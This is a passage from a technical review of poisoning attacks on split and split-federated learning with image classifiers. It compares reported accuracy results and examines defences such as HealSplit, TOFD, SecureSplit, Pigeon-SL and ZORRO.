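| Median | 5.56 | 22.66 | 28.22 | 37.86 | +9.64 |

The combined attack did more damage than the sum of its parts under two of the three rules. Wan and colleagues report that it exceeded that sum by 41.70% under Krum and 34.16% under the median. Because these percentages are relative to the sum, the Krum result looks stronger, even though its increase in percentage points is less than half the median's.

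The sum is an imperfect baseline because accuracy can hardly fall below the 10% that guessing gives, so the more one attack destroys, the less remains for the other. An alternative is to assume that each attack removes a fixed share of the model's remaining accuracy above 10%. Under the median, the model starts 62.79 points above guessing. The smashed-data attack alone leaves 91% of that and the weight attack alone leaves 64%, so two independent attacks would together leave about 58%, a loss of 26.2 points.

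By the same calculation, the expected loss is 10.0 points under Krum and 32.4 under the trimmed mean. The trimmed-mean result of 32.97 is therefore about what two independent attacks would produce, so it isn't evidence of misalignment or of interference between the two halves. The losses exceed the expected values by about 5 points under Krum and 12 under the median.

Wan and colleagues don't report variation between runs, so differences as small as those under Krum and the trimmed mean could be due to chance. The median result is the best evidence that the two halves of the attack reinforce each other. Even there, Wan and colleagues overstate the effect on accuracy a little by calling it a "collapse", since the model still classified 34.93% of images correctly.

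MISA also outperformed most of the single attacks in the same system. Label flipping lowered accuracy by about 7 points under every aggregation rule. Inner product manipulation, a federated learning attack meant to point the merged update away from the honest one, lowered it by 16.27 points under the trimmed mean and 12.26 under the median. When the clients' data was almost identically distributed, MISA still lowered accuracy by roughly 20 points. The only attack that outperformed MISA in the comparison of rules was weight poisoning fitted to Krum, used under that rule, so one manipulation fitted to the rule can do more damage than two generic ones.

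### Combinations under plain averaging

The HealSplit and TOFD papers tested plain averaging as the baseline for their defences, and they ran each manipulation alone and in combination. Wan and colleagues didn't test plain averaging.

Both studies used ResNet-18 on MNIST with 20% malicious clients. Xie and Lyu trained with ten clients for 100 epochs, while Xie and colleagues trained with 100 clients for 300 epochs. If each study divided MNIST's 60,000 training images equally, each client held 6,000 images in the first study and 600 in the second. Xie and colleagues also ran every attack on non-IID data.

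The table gives test accuracy, with the accuracy loss in brackets. The TOFD paper lists accuracy under attack and the loss, so the accuracies without an attack are the sums of the two.

| Manipulation | Xie and Lyu, 10 clients | Xie and colleagues, 100 clients, uniform data | Xie and colleagues, 100 clients, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.90% | 95.58% | 93.63% |
| Inputs | 10.12% (86.78) | 10.73% (84.85) | 10.29% (83.34) |
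| Labels | 79.23% (17.67) | 60.02% (35.56) | 48.53% (45.10) |
| Smashed data | 96.90% (0.00) | 91.87% (3.71) | 74.95% (18.68) |
| Weights | 44.74% (52.16) | 18.56% (77.02) | 16.21% (77.42) |
| Inputs and smashed data | 9.19% (87.71) | 10.69% (84.89) | 10.66% (82.97) |
| Labels and smashed data | 64.82% (32.08) | 43.01% (52.57) | 29.34% (64.29) |
| Weights and smashed data | 68.22% (28.68) | 65.72% (29.86) | 56.27% (37.36) |

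The three pairs behave quite differently.

#### Inputs and smashed data

False inputs alone reduced the model to guessing, so adding false smashed data could do no further damage. A model that gives the same answer for every MNIST test image scores between about 9% and 11%, depending on the digit, so the small differences between these results are not meaningful. On non-IID data, the accuracy losses from each manipulation alone add up to 102 percentage points, more than the model's starting accuracy.

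Both papers use this pair of manipulations as their default attack. The pair is a severe test for a defence, but testing it under plain averaging can't establish whether the two manipulations strengthen each other.

#### Labels and smashed data

On uniform data, false labels and false smashed data together caused a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses. With ten clients, false smashed data had no effect by itself, but adding it to false labels raised the loss from 17.67 points to 32.08. With 100 clients, the separate losses added up to 39.27 points, while the combined loss was 52.57.

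On non-IID data, the combined attack lowered accuracy by 64.29 points, almost exactly the sum of the separate losses (63.78). But false labels alone had already lowered accuracy to 48.53%, which left less for the other attack to remove. If each attack had independently removed a fixed share of the accuracy above random guessing, the combined loss would have been about 54 points. By that measure, the combination did more damage than expected in all three settings.

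One explanation of why false smashed data did so little alone is that it lay far from honest data and the server learned it as a separate group. The combined attack's result is hard to reconcile with this. If the false smashed data had also formed a separate group in that attack, the false labels would have belonged to that group and should have done less damage than false labels on ordinary smashed data, but they did more. The false smashed data in the combined attack must therefore have lain where it affected the server's predictions for honest records.

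An attack that follows the gradient would have this effect because, as in the toy example, a false label reverses the direction of the push. The smashed data then moves deeper into its true class, among the honest records that the false label contradicts. Both papers list an "attack learning rate" among their settings, which suggests that some of the attacks followed a gradient, though neither paper gives the rule for choosing δz. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* also describes label poisoning as significantly enhancing Wu and colleagues' smash poisoning, which is a gradient method.

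#### Weights and smashed data

MISA also combines false smashed data with false weights, but here the combination did much less damage than false weights alone. In the ten-client test, adding false smashed data to false weights raised accuracy from 44.74% to 68.22%. With 100 clients, accuracy rose from 18.56% to 65.72% on uniform data and from 16.21% to 56.27% on non-IID data.

The limit set by random guessing could stop a second manipulation from adding to the damage, but it can't explain a decrease in damage.

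### Why the results for weights and smashed data conflict

The aggregation rules explain only part of the conflict. When Xie and Lyu used the median, false weights alone lowered accuracy by 30.94 points and the combination lowered it by 47.20, so false smashed data made the attack stronger, as it did in MISA. The combined loss was still below the sum of the separate losses, 56.21 points. However, the two studies disagree even when both use Krum. Adding false smashed data increased the damage in MISA, but in Xie and Lyu's test it raised accuracy from 15.91% to 76.20%.

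#### Variation between runs

Xie and Lyu's result for false weights under plain averaging is 44.74%, with a large spread of 19.73 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, three runs with accuracies of 25%, 45% and 65% would give about the same mean and spread, and the best of them would almost match the combined attack's 68.22%. Xie and Lyu don't give the number of runs. Judging by their result alone, the apparent benefit of adding false smashed data might be luck.

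TOFD reports the same reversal with ten times as many clients, on both uniform and non-IID data, with gaps of 47 and 40 points, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the replication isn't fully independent, because both of HealSplit's authors also worked on TOFD and the two teams may have shared code. A programming error in the combined attack could therefore have affected both papers.

#### Strength of each part

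The weight poisoning may have been weaker in the combined attack. Both papers list 30,000 "coordinate updates", and HealSplit specifies that this is per round. If that was a limit on the whole attack, an attacker using two manipulations would have had fewer updates for each. The two malicious clients might also have divided the work, with one altering weights and the other smashed data.

The drop in spread, from 19.73 points for false weights alone to 0.48 for the combination, fits this idea. If the same weight attack had been running at full strength, its instability should have carried over to the combination.

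If the weight poisoning was weaker in the combined attack, the reason was probably specific to the weights, because a shared budget or a division of labour should have weakened the other pairs as well. With ten clients, dividing the work would have left one client sending false labels and the other sending false smashed data, which had no effect by itself. The combined loss should then have been smaller than the 17.67 points that two clients with false labels caused, but it was 32.08 points.

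#### Coordination between the parts

The manipulations may instead have worked against each other. In the toy example, the right kind of false smashed data helps the server adapt to a corrupted client-side model. Something similar could happen in a real network if the attackers' smashed data resembles what honest clients send after receiving the false weights.

A comparable effect occurs in ordinary federated learning, where *Infighting in the Dark* (2024) found that backdoor attackers who don't collude interfere with each other. This happened both when two attackers used the same method and when three used different ones. That study involved separate attackers, whereas here the conflict would be between two parts of one attack.

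A lack of coordination can't be the whole explanation, because MISA doesn't coordinate its parts either. The attacks also differ in how they build the false weights. MISA starts from the honest clients' models and adds a perturbation, without using the gradients that the server returns to the attacker, so the attacker's false smashed data can't directly spoil the false weights.

An attacker could also build false weights by using the returned gradients in reverse, training its layers to increase the loss. This requires gradients computed on its real smashed data. If it sends false smashed data, the server returns gradients for the false data instead, and using them in reverse may no longer raise the loss on real records. If the attackers in the HealSplit and TOFD tests worked this way, adding false smashed data would have weakened their weight poisoning but not their label poisoning.

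This would explain more of the pattern than the other possibilities, but it is a guess, because neither paper describes how its attackers chose Δθ. A direct test would use identical false weights with and without smashed-data poisoning, and repeat the comparison with several random seeds.

### Damage that continues after the attack

DatasetSmash, LabelSmash and WeightSmash are Wu and colleagues' versions of the same three pairs. The abstract of *Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* doesn't rank them, but the attacks it describes as disruptive allow a rough comparison.

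The abstract names LabelSmash but not label poisoning alone. This is weak evidence that false smashed data made false labels more harmful, which agrees with the other two studies. The abstract names both weight poisoning and WeightSmash, so it doesn't show which was worse. It doesn't name DatasetSmash, although the same pair of manipulations was the most destructive combination in the HealSplit and TOFD tests.

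The abstract groups attacks that disrupted a converged model with those that kept harming accuracy after the attackers stopped, so it isn't clear which of the named attacks had lasting effects. HealSplit's figures don't show this either, because the attackers in its experiments continued until training ended.

Honest training may not repair the damage after the attackers are gone. In the earlier toy example of sequential SL, it took only two training steps to recover from a false weight of −9, but that example had no ReLU. Suppose the client's layer computes *wx* and replaces negative results with 0, and that the inputs, like pixel brightness, are never negative. With *w* = −9, the smashed data is 0 for every record. The gradient for the server's weight is then (*p* − *y*) × 0, so that weight stops changing. The ReLU also passes no gradient back to *w*, so *w* stays at −9 however long honest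 training continues.

A real network has many such units, and an attack would rarely disable all of them. Batch normalisation before the ReLU can also reactivate a unit. Still, a short attack on the weights could cause permanent damage in this way. False labels are less likely to disable units directly, because they change weights only through ordinary training steps of limited size. Adding false smashed data removes that limit for the server's first layer, where the update grows with the size of the numbers the client sends. LabelSmash could therefore disable units on the server that false labels alone would not.

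If the damage does persist, a hospital network that discovers a malicious member would have to restore a copy of the model from before the attack, as well as excluding the member. To do that, it must have kept old copies of both halves of the model and know when the attack began.

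## Which manipulations each kind of check can catch

In SFL, the fed server can check clients' weights, and the main server can check their smashed data and labels. In other systems, the server compares how well separately trained models perform on shared samples, or requires each client to prove that it has checked its own weights.

### Comparing clients' updates

Whether an aggregation rule such as the median helps depends on what the attacker changed. The table shows how many points of accuracy the median gained or lost compared with plain averaging on evenly distributed MNIST data, with 20% malicious clients. Xie and Lyu used ten clients, and Xie and colleagues used 100.

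| Manipulation | Ten clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.06 | −3.27 |
| Inputs | +36.30 | +78.12 |
| Labels | +1.21 | +22.98 |
| Smashed data | −28.33 | −16.74 |
| Weights | +18.16 | +70.78 |
| Inputs and smashed data | +2.26 | +65.25 |
| Labels and smashed data | −4.96 | +33.33 |
| Weights and smashed data | −21.58 | +9.02 |

With ten clients, the smashed-data attack was harmless under plain averaging, with an accuracy of 96.90%, but using the median lowered accuracy to 68.57%. Plain averaging, however, gives no protection against false inputs, and the server has to choose a rule without knowing which manipulation it will face.

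More elaborate rules from federated learning have the same problem. ShieldFL compares the directions of encrypted updates. In the ten-client test, its accuracy was 78.18% under false labels and 96.35% under false smashed data, but only 12.97% when attackers combined the two, compared with 64.82% for plain averaging. With 100 clients, ShieldFL's accuracy against the same combination rose to 66.96%, but its accuracy under false inputs fell from 83.73% to 11.29%. Neither paper explains these reversals. They suggest that a defence that passes separate tests on each manipulation may still fail when they are combined, and that results from a small system may not hold in a larger one.

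These rules are most useful against weight poisoning, where they inspect what the attacker changed. With 100 clients and false weights, ShieldFL reached 92.93% and DnC, which uses principal component analysis to find outlying updates, reached 91.04%, compared with 18.56% for plain averaging.

Wu and colleagues conclude in *Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* that well-chosen defences from federated learning reduce the risks, but that eliminating the harm is still difficult. They also designed a filter for malicious smashed data, and HealSplit and TOFD extend this approach.

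### HealSplit: replacing suspect samples

In HealSplit, the main server builds a graph from the smashed data it receives, linking two samples if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. Poisoned samples should form tight clusters with few links to honest ones.

The server then scores each sample with a version of PageRank, a method for ranking the nodes of a network by their links. A sample's starting score is roughly 1 divided by its number of links, so a sample with four links starts at about 0.25. The server repeatedly passes scores along the links, mixing in a baseline value for each sample, and treats low scores as suspicious. Samples in a tight cluster start low because they have many links to each other, and they have few honest neighbours to raise their scores.

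But the starting scores matter less with each repetition. In a cluster with no outside links, the average score eventually settles at the average baseline. If all samples had the same baseline, an isolated poisoned cluster would end up with the same average score as the honest samples. The detector therefore needs either few repetitions or lower baselines for poisoned samples, and Xie and Lyu don't specify how they set the number of repetitions or the baselines.

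Discarding the suspect samples would leave less training data, so the server replaces them. It trains a generative adversarial network on the samples it considers clean and uses the network to generate substitute smashed data. It keeps a substitute only if a smaller "student" network confidently assigns it to the class on the label. This can also repair label poisoning, because a substitute that matches the label is a correct training example even if the label was false for the original sample.

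The student learns from two other networks. One models clean data, and the other also uses the anomaly scores and the clients' identities to learn what attacks look like. Removing this training lowered accuracy on MNIST from 93.88% to 74.38% when clients falsified inputs and smashed data. The defence therefore depends on good substitutes as well as on detecting poisoned samples.

HealSplit kept accuracy above 92% under all seven attacks in Xie and Lyu's main test, compared with 97.17% without an attack. Their proof that substitution reduces variation in the server's gradients assumes that every client has the same proportion of clean samples, which is not true when eight clients are honest and two poison their data.

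### TOFD: testing each class separately

TOFD sorts smashed data by label before comparing clients. Each round has five steps:

1. For each client and class, the server compresses the smashed data and calculates its mean and spread. It then measures the distance to its record of that class from earlier rounds. In one dimension, if the means differ by 4 and the standard deviations by 3, the distance is 5.
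2. The server looks for clients with unusually large distances. Suppose seven clients have distances of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 2.4 and 5.0. The median is 1.4, and the median deviation from it is 0.2. With a cutoff of three scaled deviations, which is about 2.3 here, the last two clients become suspects.
3. The server checks whether each suspect might be honest but unusual. It measures how much the suspect's data would shift the pooled data of the trusted clients. If the shift is no larger than the biggest one caused by removing a single trusted client, it clears the suspect.
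4. For the remaining suspects, the server removes only samples that lie far from its record of the class. If the trusted clients' sample distances have an upper quartile of 4 and an interquartile range of 2, the limit is between 6 and 8, depending on how varied the class is.
5. The server trains a separate model on the removed samples to learn the patterns the attack creates. It then trains the server-side model to disagree with that model on those samples.

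Step 3 protects a hospital with unusual patients, which the median or Krum might treat as an attacker. Step 4 keeps useful data from clients that poison only some of their records. When Xie and colleagues discarded all data from the identified clients instead, accuracy under false inputs and false smashed data fell from 85.81% to 77.20%. Step 5 is meant to counter damage that enters through the merged client-side layers, but removing it lowered accuracy by only 1.42 points in the same test. That attack didn't directly alter weights, so the test doesn't show how much step 5 helps against weight poisoning.

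TOFD's advantage over simpler rules depends on the attack. On uniform data with 100 clients, it beat Krum by only one to three points when attackers changed inputs, labels or weights alone. The margin was 17 points when they changed smashed data, and five to nine points for the three attacks that combined two manipulations.

TOFD's advantage over the median is also smaller when there are fewer attackers. Under false inputs and false smashed data, with non-IID clients, TOFD reached 81.79% and the median 72.94% when 20% of clients were malicious. When 5% were malicious, TOFD reached 91.04% and the median 87.85%. An operator who expects few attackers might reasonably choose the median for its simplicity.

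### The retest of HealSplit

Xie and colleagues also tested HealSplit against the same attacks. The table compares their results with the original ones.

| Manipulation | HealSplit, original test | HealSplit, retest on uniform data | HealSplit, retest on non-IID data | TOFD, uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.17% | 95.50% | 93.28% | 96.02% |
| Inputs | 96.86% | 91.28% | 88.15% | 92.92% |
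| Labels | 96.72% | 67.17% | 54.56% | 92.69% |
| Smashed data | 96.75% | 93.59% | 80.86% | 95.35% |
| Weights | 95.99% | 91.86% | 86.27% | 93.95% |
| Inputs and smashed data | 93.88% | 80.34% | 75.11% | 85.81% |
| Labels and smashed data | 93.88% | 49.53% | 36.14% | 83.70% |
| Weights and smashed data | 92.44% | 88.19% | 81.16% | 93.35% |

HealSplit's accuracy fell in every row, and it fell most under attacks with false labels. On uniform data, it fell from 96.72% to 67.17% under label poisoning, and from 93.88% to 49.53% under false labels combined with false smashed data.

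The retest used ten times as many clients and three times as many epochs, and false labels did more harm in it even under plain averaging. But a stronger attack doesn't fully explain the result, because HealSplit prevented almost all of the damage from label poisoning in the original test and only about a fifth of it in the retest.

The number of training steps between merges may be part of the reason. HealSplit's graph compares smashed data without using the labels, so it can detect false labels only after they have changed the malicious client's layers. If the clients shared MNIST's 60,000 training images equally and merged after one pass, each would take about 94 steps between merges in the original test and about five in the retest. Five steps would give the malicious client's layers little time to drift from the honest clients' layers. Neither paper tests this explanation.

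HealSplit and TOFD share authors, who presumably knew how to run TOFD correctly but were presenting a new defence that needed to outperform it. An outside group would have to repeat both tests to show which figures are typical.

### Does all poisoning show in smashed data?

HealSplit and TOFD both rely on the claim that every kind of attack shows up in smashed data. This claim holds better for altered inputs than for false labels or weights.

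TOFD can detect false labels by comparing records with the same label, but it works best when a client mislabels many records. Suppose, in one dimension, that real 3s lie around 0 and real 4s around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. If all the records a client labels as 4s are really 3s, its distance from the record for class 4 is 10. If only 1% of them are, the distance is about 0.4, which could easily be normal variation. TOFD then treats all of that client's records in the class as honest, because it examines individual samples only from suspected clients. A few false labels would also do less harm, but El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's results suggest that carefully chosen ones could still matter.

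False weights are harder to trace. If an attacker alters only the weights it submits, every client's smashed data changes together in the next round. TOFD's test for suspects compares each client's distance with the median distance, so it wouldn't single out the attacker.

Yet both defences did well in tests of weight poisoning. False weights caused severe damage without a defence, but HealSplit reached 95.99% and TOFD 93.95%. Neither paper explains how inspecting smashed data prevented the damage. The attackers may have run their own data through the altered weights before the merge, which would have made their smashed data look unusual. If so, these results don't show how the defences would handle an attacker who poisons the weights but sends normal smashed data.

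The fed server could inspect the weights directly while the main server filters the smashed data. Neither paper reports testing its filter together with a robust rule for merging client-side weights. Such a test would be useful because ShieldFL and DnC did almost as well as TOFD against false weights alone.

### SecureSplit: excluding backdoor triggers

SecureSplit filters smashed data in vertical SL to stop backdoors, which are harder to notice because the attacker changes only a small share of the records. The server joins all clients' smashed data for each record before checking it, so excluding a poisoned record also discards the honest clients' parts of it.

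The server first compresses each record's smashed data to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring records close together. It then expands the result with a polynomial transformation to exaggerate small differences, because a trigger may shift the original smashed data only slightly. When *SecureSplit* used a simple distance filter on the untransformed data, between 45% and 67% of backdoor attempts on CIFAR-10 still succeeded.

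Next, the server finds the median of each coordinate and draws a sphere around the resulting point, just large enough to hold half the records. It then enlarges the sphere to avoid discarding too many honest records, but enlarges it less when the data is widely spread. With the default settings, a radius of 4 becomes 6 if the measured variance is 0.5, but only 4.4 if the variance is 8.5. The server trains only on the records inside the enlarged sphere.

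The main tests had four clients, one of them malicious, and 1% of the records were poisoned. Without a defence, five attacks succeeded between 43% and 94% of the time across four image datasets. With SecureSplit, they succeeded between 2% and 9% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same or improved. With VFLIP, an earlier defence that tries to clean smashed data with an autoencoder, they succeeded up to 32% of the time.

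SecureSplit assumes that most records are honest. It kept attack success on CIFAR-10 below 10% in tests with up to 10% of records poisoned, but the assumption would fail only if at least half were poisoned. The filter also ignores labels, so it could exclude a rare class that lies far from the median. Accuracy on the four datasets tested does not suggest that this happened, but their classes are fairly balanced.

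*SecureSplit* also applies the method to U-shaped SL with ten clients, two of them malicious. Attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 94% to 4%, compared with 32% under SafeSplit, which Rieger and colleagues designed for U-shaped SL. Here the filter inspects only what passes from the client's head to the server, not the tail or the gradients that the client sends back.

### Pigeon-SL: keeping the group that performs best

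Sequential SL has no parallel updates to compare, so *Pigeon-SL* (Park, Quek and Seo, 2025) creates some by dividing the clients into groups. If at most *N* clients are malicious, the server randomly forms *N* + 1 groups, so at least one group has no malicious clients. For example, if three of 12 clients are malicious, the server forms four groups of three, and at least one group is entirely honest.

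All groups start from the same model and train separate copies in turns. The last client in each group runs a shared set of labelled samples through its layers and sends the smashed data to the server, which computes the loss. The server keeps only the model with the lowest loss, then forms new groups that all start from it.

A malicious last client could pass this test honestly and then hand over altered weights. To catch this, the first client in each new group runs the shared samples through the weights it received. At least one of these clients is honest, so if the weights have changed, its smashed data won't match the values from the test. When there is a mismatch, the server returns to the previous round and picks another group.

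A malicious first client could undermine this check by reporting false values when the weights are correct. The server would detect a mismatch but could not identify who caused it, and might discard an honest group's work.

Park and colleagues tested three attacks, in which malicious clients shifted every label by three classes, replaced 90% of their smashed data with random noise, or poisoned the weights by reversing the gradients they received from the server.

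The Pigeon-SL paper reports its results as accuracy curves. With three malicious clients out of 12 on MNIST, ordinary SL was unstable under false labels and reversed gradients, while Pigeon-SL trained steadily. With four malicious clients out of 20 on CIFAR-10, noisy smashed data prevented ordinary SL from learning, but Pigeon-SL still learned. Performance declined as the number of attackers rose, in tests with up to five malicious clients out of 12 and nine out of 20.

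The selection step measures the outcome of training, so it doesn't depend on which quantity the attacker changed. It can miss a backdoor, because a model that responds to a trigger but performs normally on the shared samples would have a low loss. It can also miss an attack on a class that is rare in those samples. Park and colleagues didn't test backdoors.

The method also requires 3,000 labelled samples that all clients can see. This is easy to arrange with MNIST, but a group of hospitals may have chosen SL because they can't share labelled scans. The system model also assumes that all clients' data comes from the same distribution. If one honest hospital has unusual patients, any group that includes it might have a higher loss and rarely be selected.

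Discarding all groups but one also wastes most of the training, three quarters of it when there are four groups. The variant Pigeon-SL+ makes up for this by training the winning group three more times, which takes 21 client turns per round instead of the 12 in ordinary SL. The paper's overhead estimates include no further validation for these extra turns, so it seems that a malicious client in the winning group could behave well until the selection and attack afterwards.

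### ZORRO: proving that a client ran the check

In ZORRO, a defence for U-shaped SL, each client checks its own head and tail and then proves that it did so correctly, so that it doesn't have to show these layers to the server.

Each client receives the three most recent accepted models and trains a fourth from the one marked as the best starting point. It then uses a discrete cosine transform to convert each model's latest weight update into frequencies. Each model's score is the sum of the absolute values of its low-frequency components. Sheybani and colleagues expect a backdoor to raise this score, because the model has to reverse some of what it learned from honest data.

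The client drops the model with the highest score and uses the one with the lowest as the next starting point. To keep training progressing, it first multiplies the newest model's score by 0.7 and divides the oldest model's by 0.7. Suppose the three old models score 7, 8 and 9, from oldest to newest, and the new one scores 10. The adjusted scores are 10, 8, 9 and 7, so the client drops the oldest model and continues from the new one. If poisoning had raised the new model's score to 20, its adjusted score would be 14 and the client would drop it.

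A malicious client could lie about these scores, so the client must give the next client and the server a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The proof confirms that the client used the weights it had committed to, calculated the scores correctly, and dropped the right model. Verifying the full transform would be slow, so the proof checks it on a random vector instead. This was about 100 times faster, and a wrong result would almost certainly fail the check.

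The proof doesn't cover the training. A client can use false inputs or labels, send false smashed data or gradients, and still give a valid proof about its weights. Protection therefore depends on whether the score reveals the damage. In the example above, the new model becomes the next starting point as long as its original score is below about 11.4, even if it contains a backdoor. The score covers only the head and tail, so it also doesn't reflect changes that affect only the server's backbone.

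In Sheybani and colleagues' tests, with two of ten clients malicious, the score reduced backdoor success on CIFAR-10 from 93.29% to 4.45%, close to the 3.30% of a hypothetical defence that always identifies poisoned models. Backdoor success was below 5% on every dataset except MNIST, where the trigger probably caused even clean models to misclassify images.

A poisoned model doesn't have to be removed at once, since it does no harm unless another client continues training from it. With the small MicronNet network, ZORRO removed a poisoned model in only 55.48% of the cases where it could have, yet the backdoor success rate was 5.64%.

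### Attackers who know the check

HealSplit, TOFD, SecureSplit and ZORRO all remained useful against attackers that adapted to them, though some lost part of their benefit.

Xie and Lyu found that HealSplit's accuracy dropped noticeably when the attacker imitated the anomaly scores of clean data. This happened because some poisoned samples went undetected and then affected the networks that generate and check the substitutes. For TOFD, Xie and colleagues found that the remaining damage built up through repeated merges when the attacker stayed within the margin the defence allows for unusual clients. Both defences still did better than the strongest alternatives in these tests.

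SecureSplit was largely unaffected when one of four clients was malicious, with attack success rates of 5% to 8%. When three of eight were malicious, attacks designed to evade it succeeded up to 14% of the time, compared with 4% to 7% for other attacks.

Sheybani and colleagues tried several ways to hide a backdoor from ZORRO, including noise, a smaller share of poisoned data and different learning rates. They state that the backdoor's success rate stayed below 4%, but their results list 6.20% for the attack with noise, about twice the rate of the default attack. Six of the nine attacks gave identical final accuracy and backdoor success. This probably means no client continued from a poisoned model in those runs, which used the same random seeds.

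A detector can be useful even when it catches nothing, because staying within the range it accepts limits the attacker. But these tests don't establish the most damage an informed attacker could do. The designers of each defence also designed the attacks on it, and each attack targets a particular part of the defence. Another attacker might find a weakness the designers overlooked.

### Coverage by manipulation

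The first seven rows of the table give accuracy on uniform MNIST data for the median, HealSplit and TOFD. Where a cell has two figures, the first is from Xie and Lyu's test with ten clients and the second from Xie and colleagues' test with 100. "Helped" means Park and colleagues reported that training went better than in ordinary SL. The last two rows give backdoor success rates, so lower is better. "Untested" means the papers compared here report no such test.

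| Manipulation | Median | HealSplit | TOFD | SecureSplit | Pigeon-SL | ZORRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 46%, 89% | 97%, 91% | 93% | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Labels | 80%, 83% | 97%, 67% | 93% | Untested | Helped | Untested |
| Smashed data | 69%, 75% | 97%, 94% | 95% | Untested | Helped | Untested |
| Weights | 63%, 89% | 96%, 92% | 94% | Untested | Helped (reversed gradients) | Untested |
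| Inputs and smashed data | 11%, 76% | 94%, 80% | 86% | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Labels and smashed data | 60%, 76% | 94%, 50% | 84% | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Weights and smashed data | 47%, 75% | 92%, 88% | 93% | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Backdoor with a trigger in the inputs | Untested | Untested | Untested | 3–9% | Untested | Below 5% on five datasets, 37% on MNIST |
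| Backdoor with a trigger in the smashed data | Untested | Untested | Untested | 2–7% | Untested | Untested |
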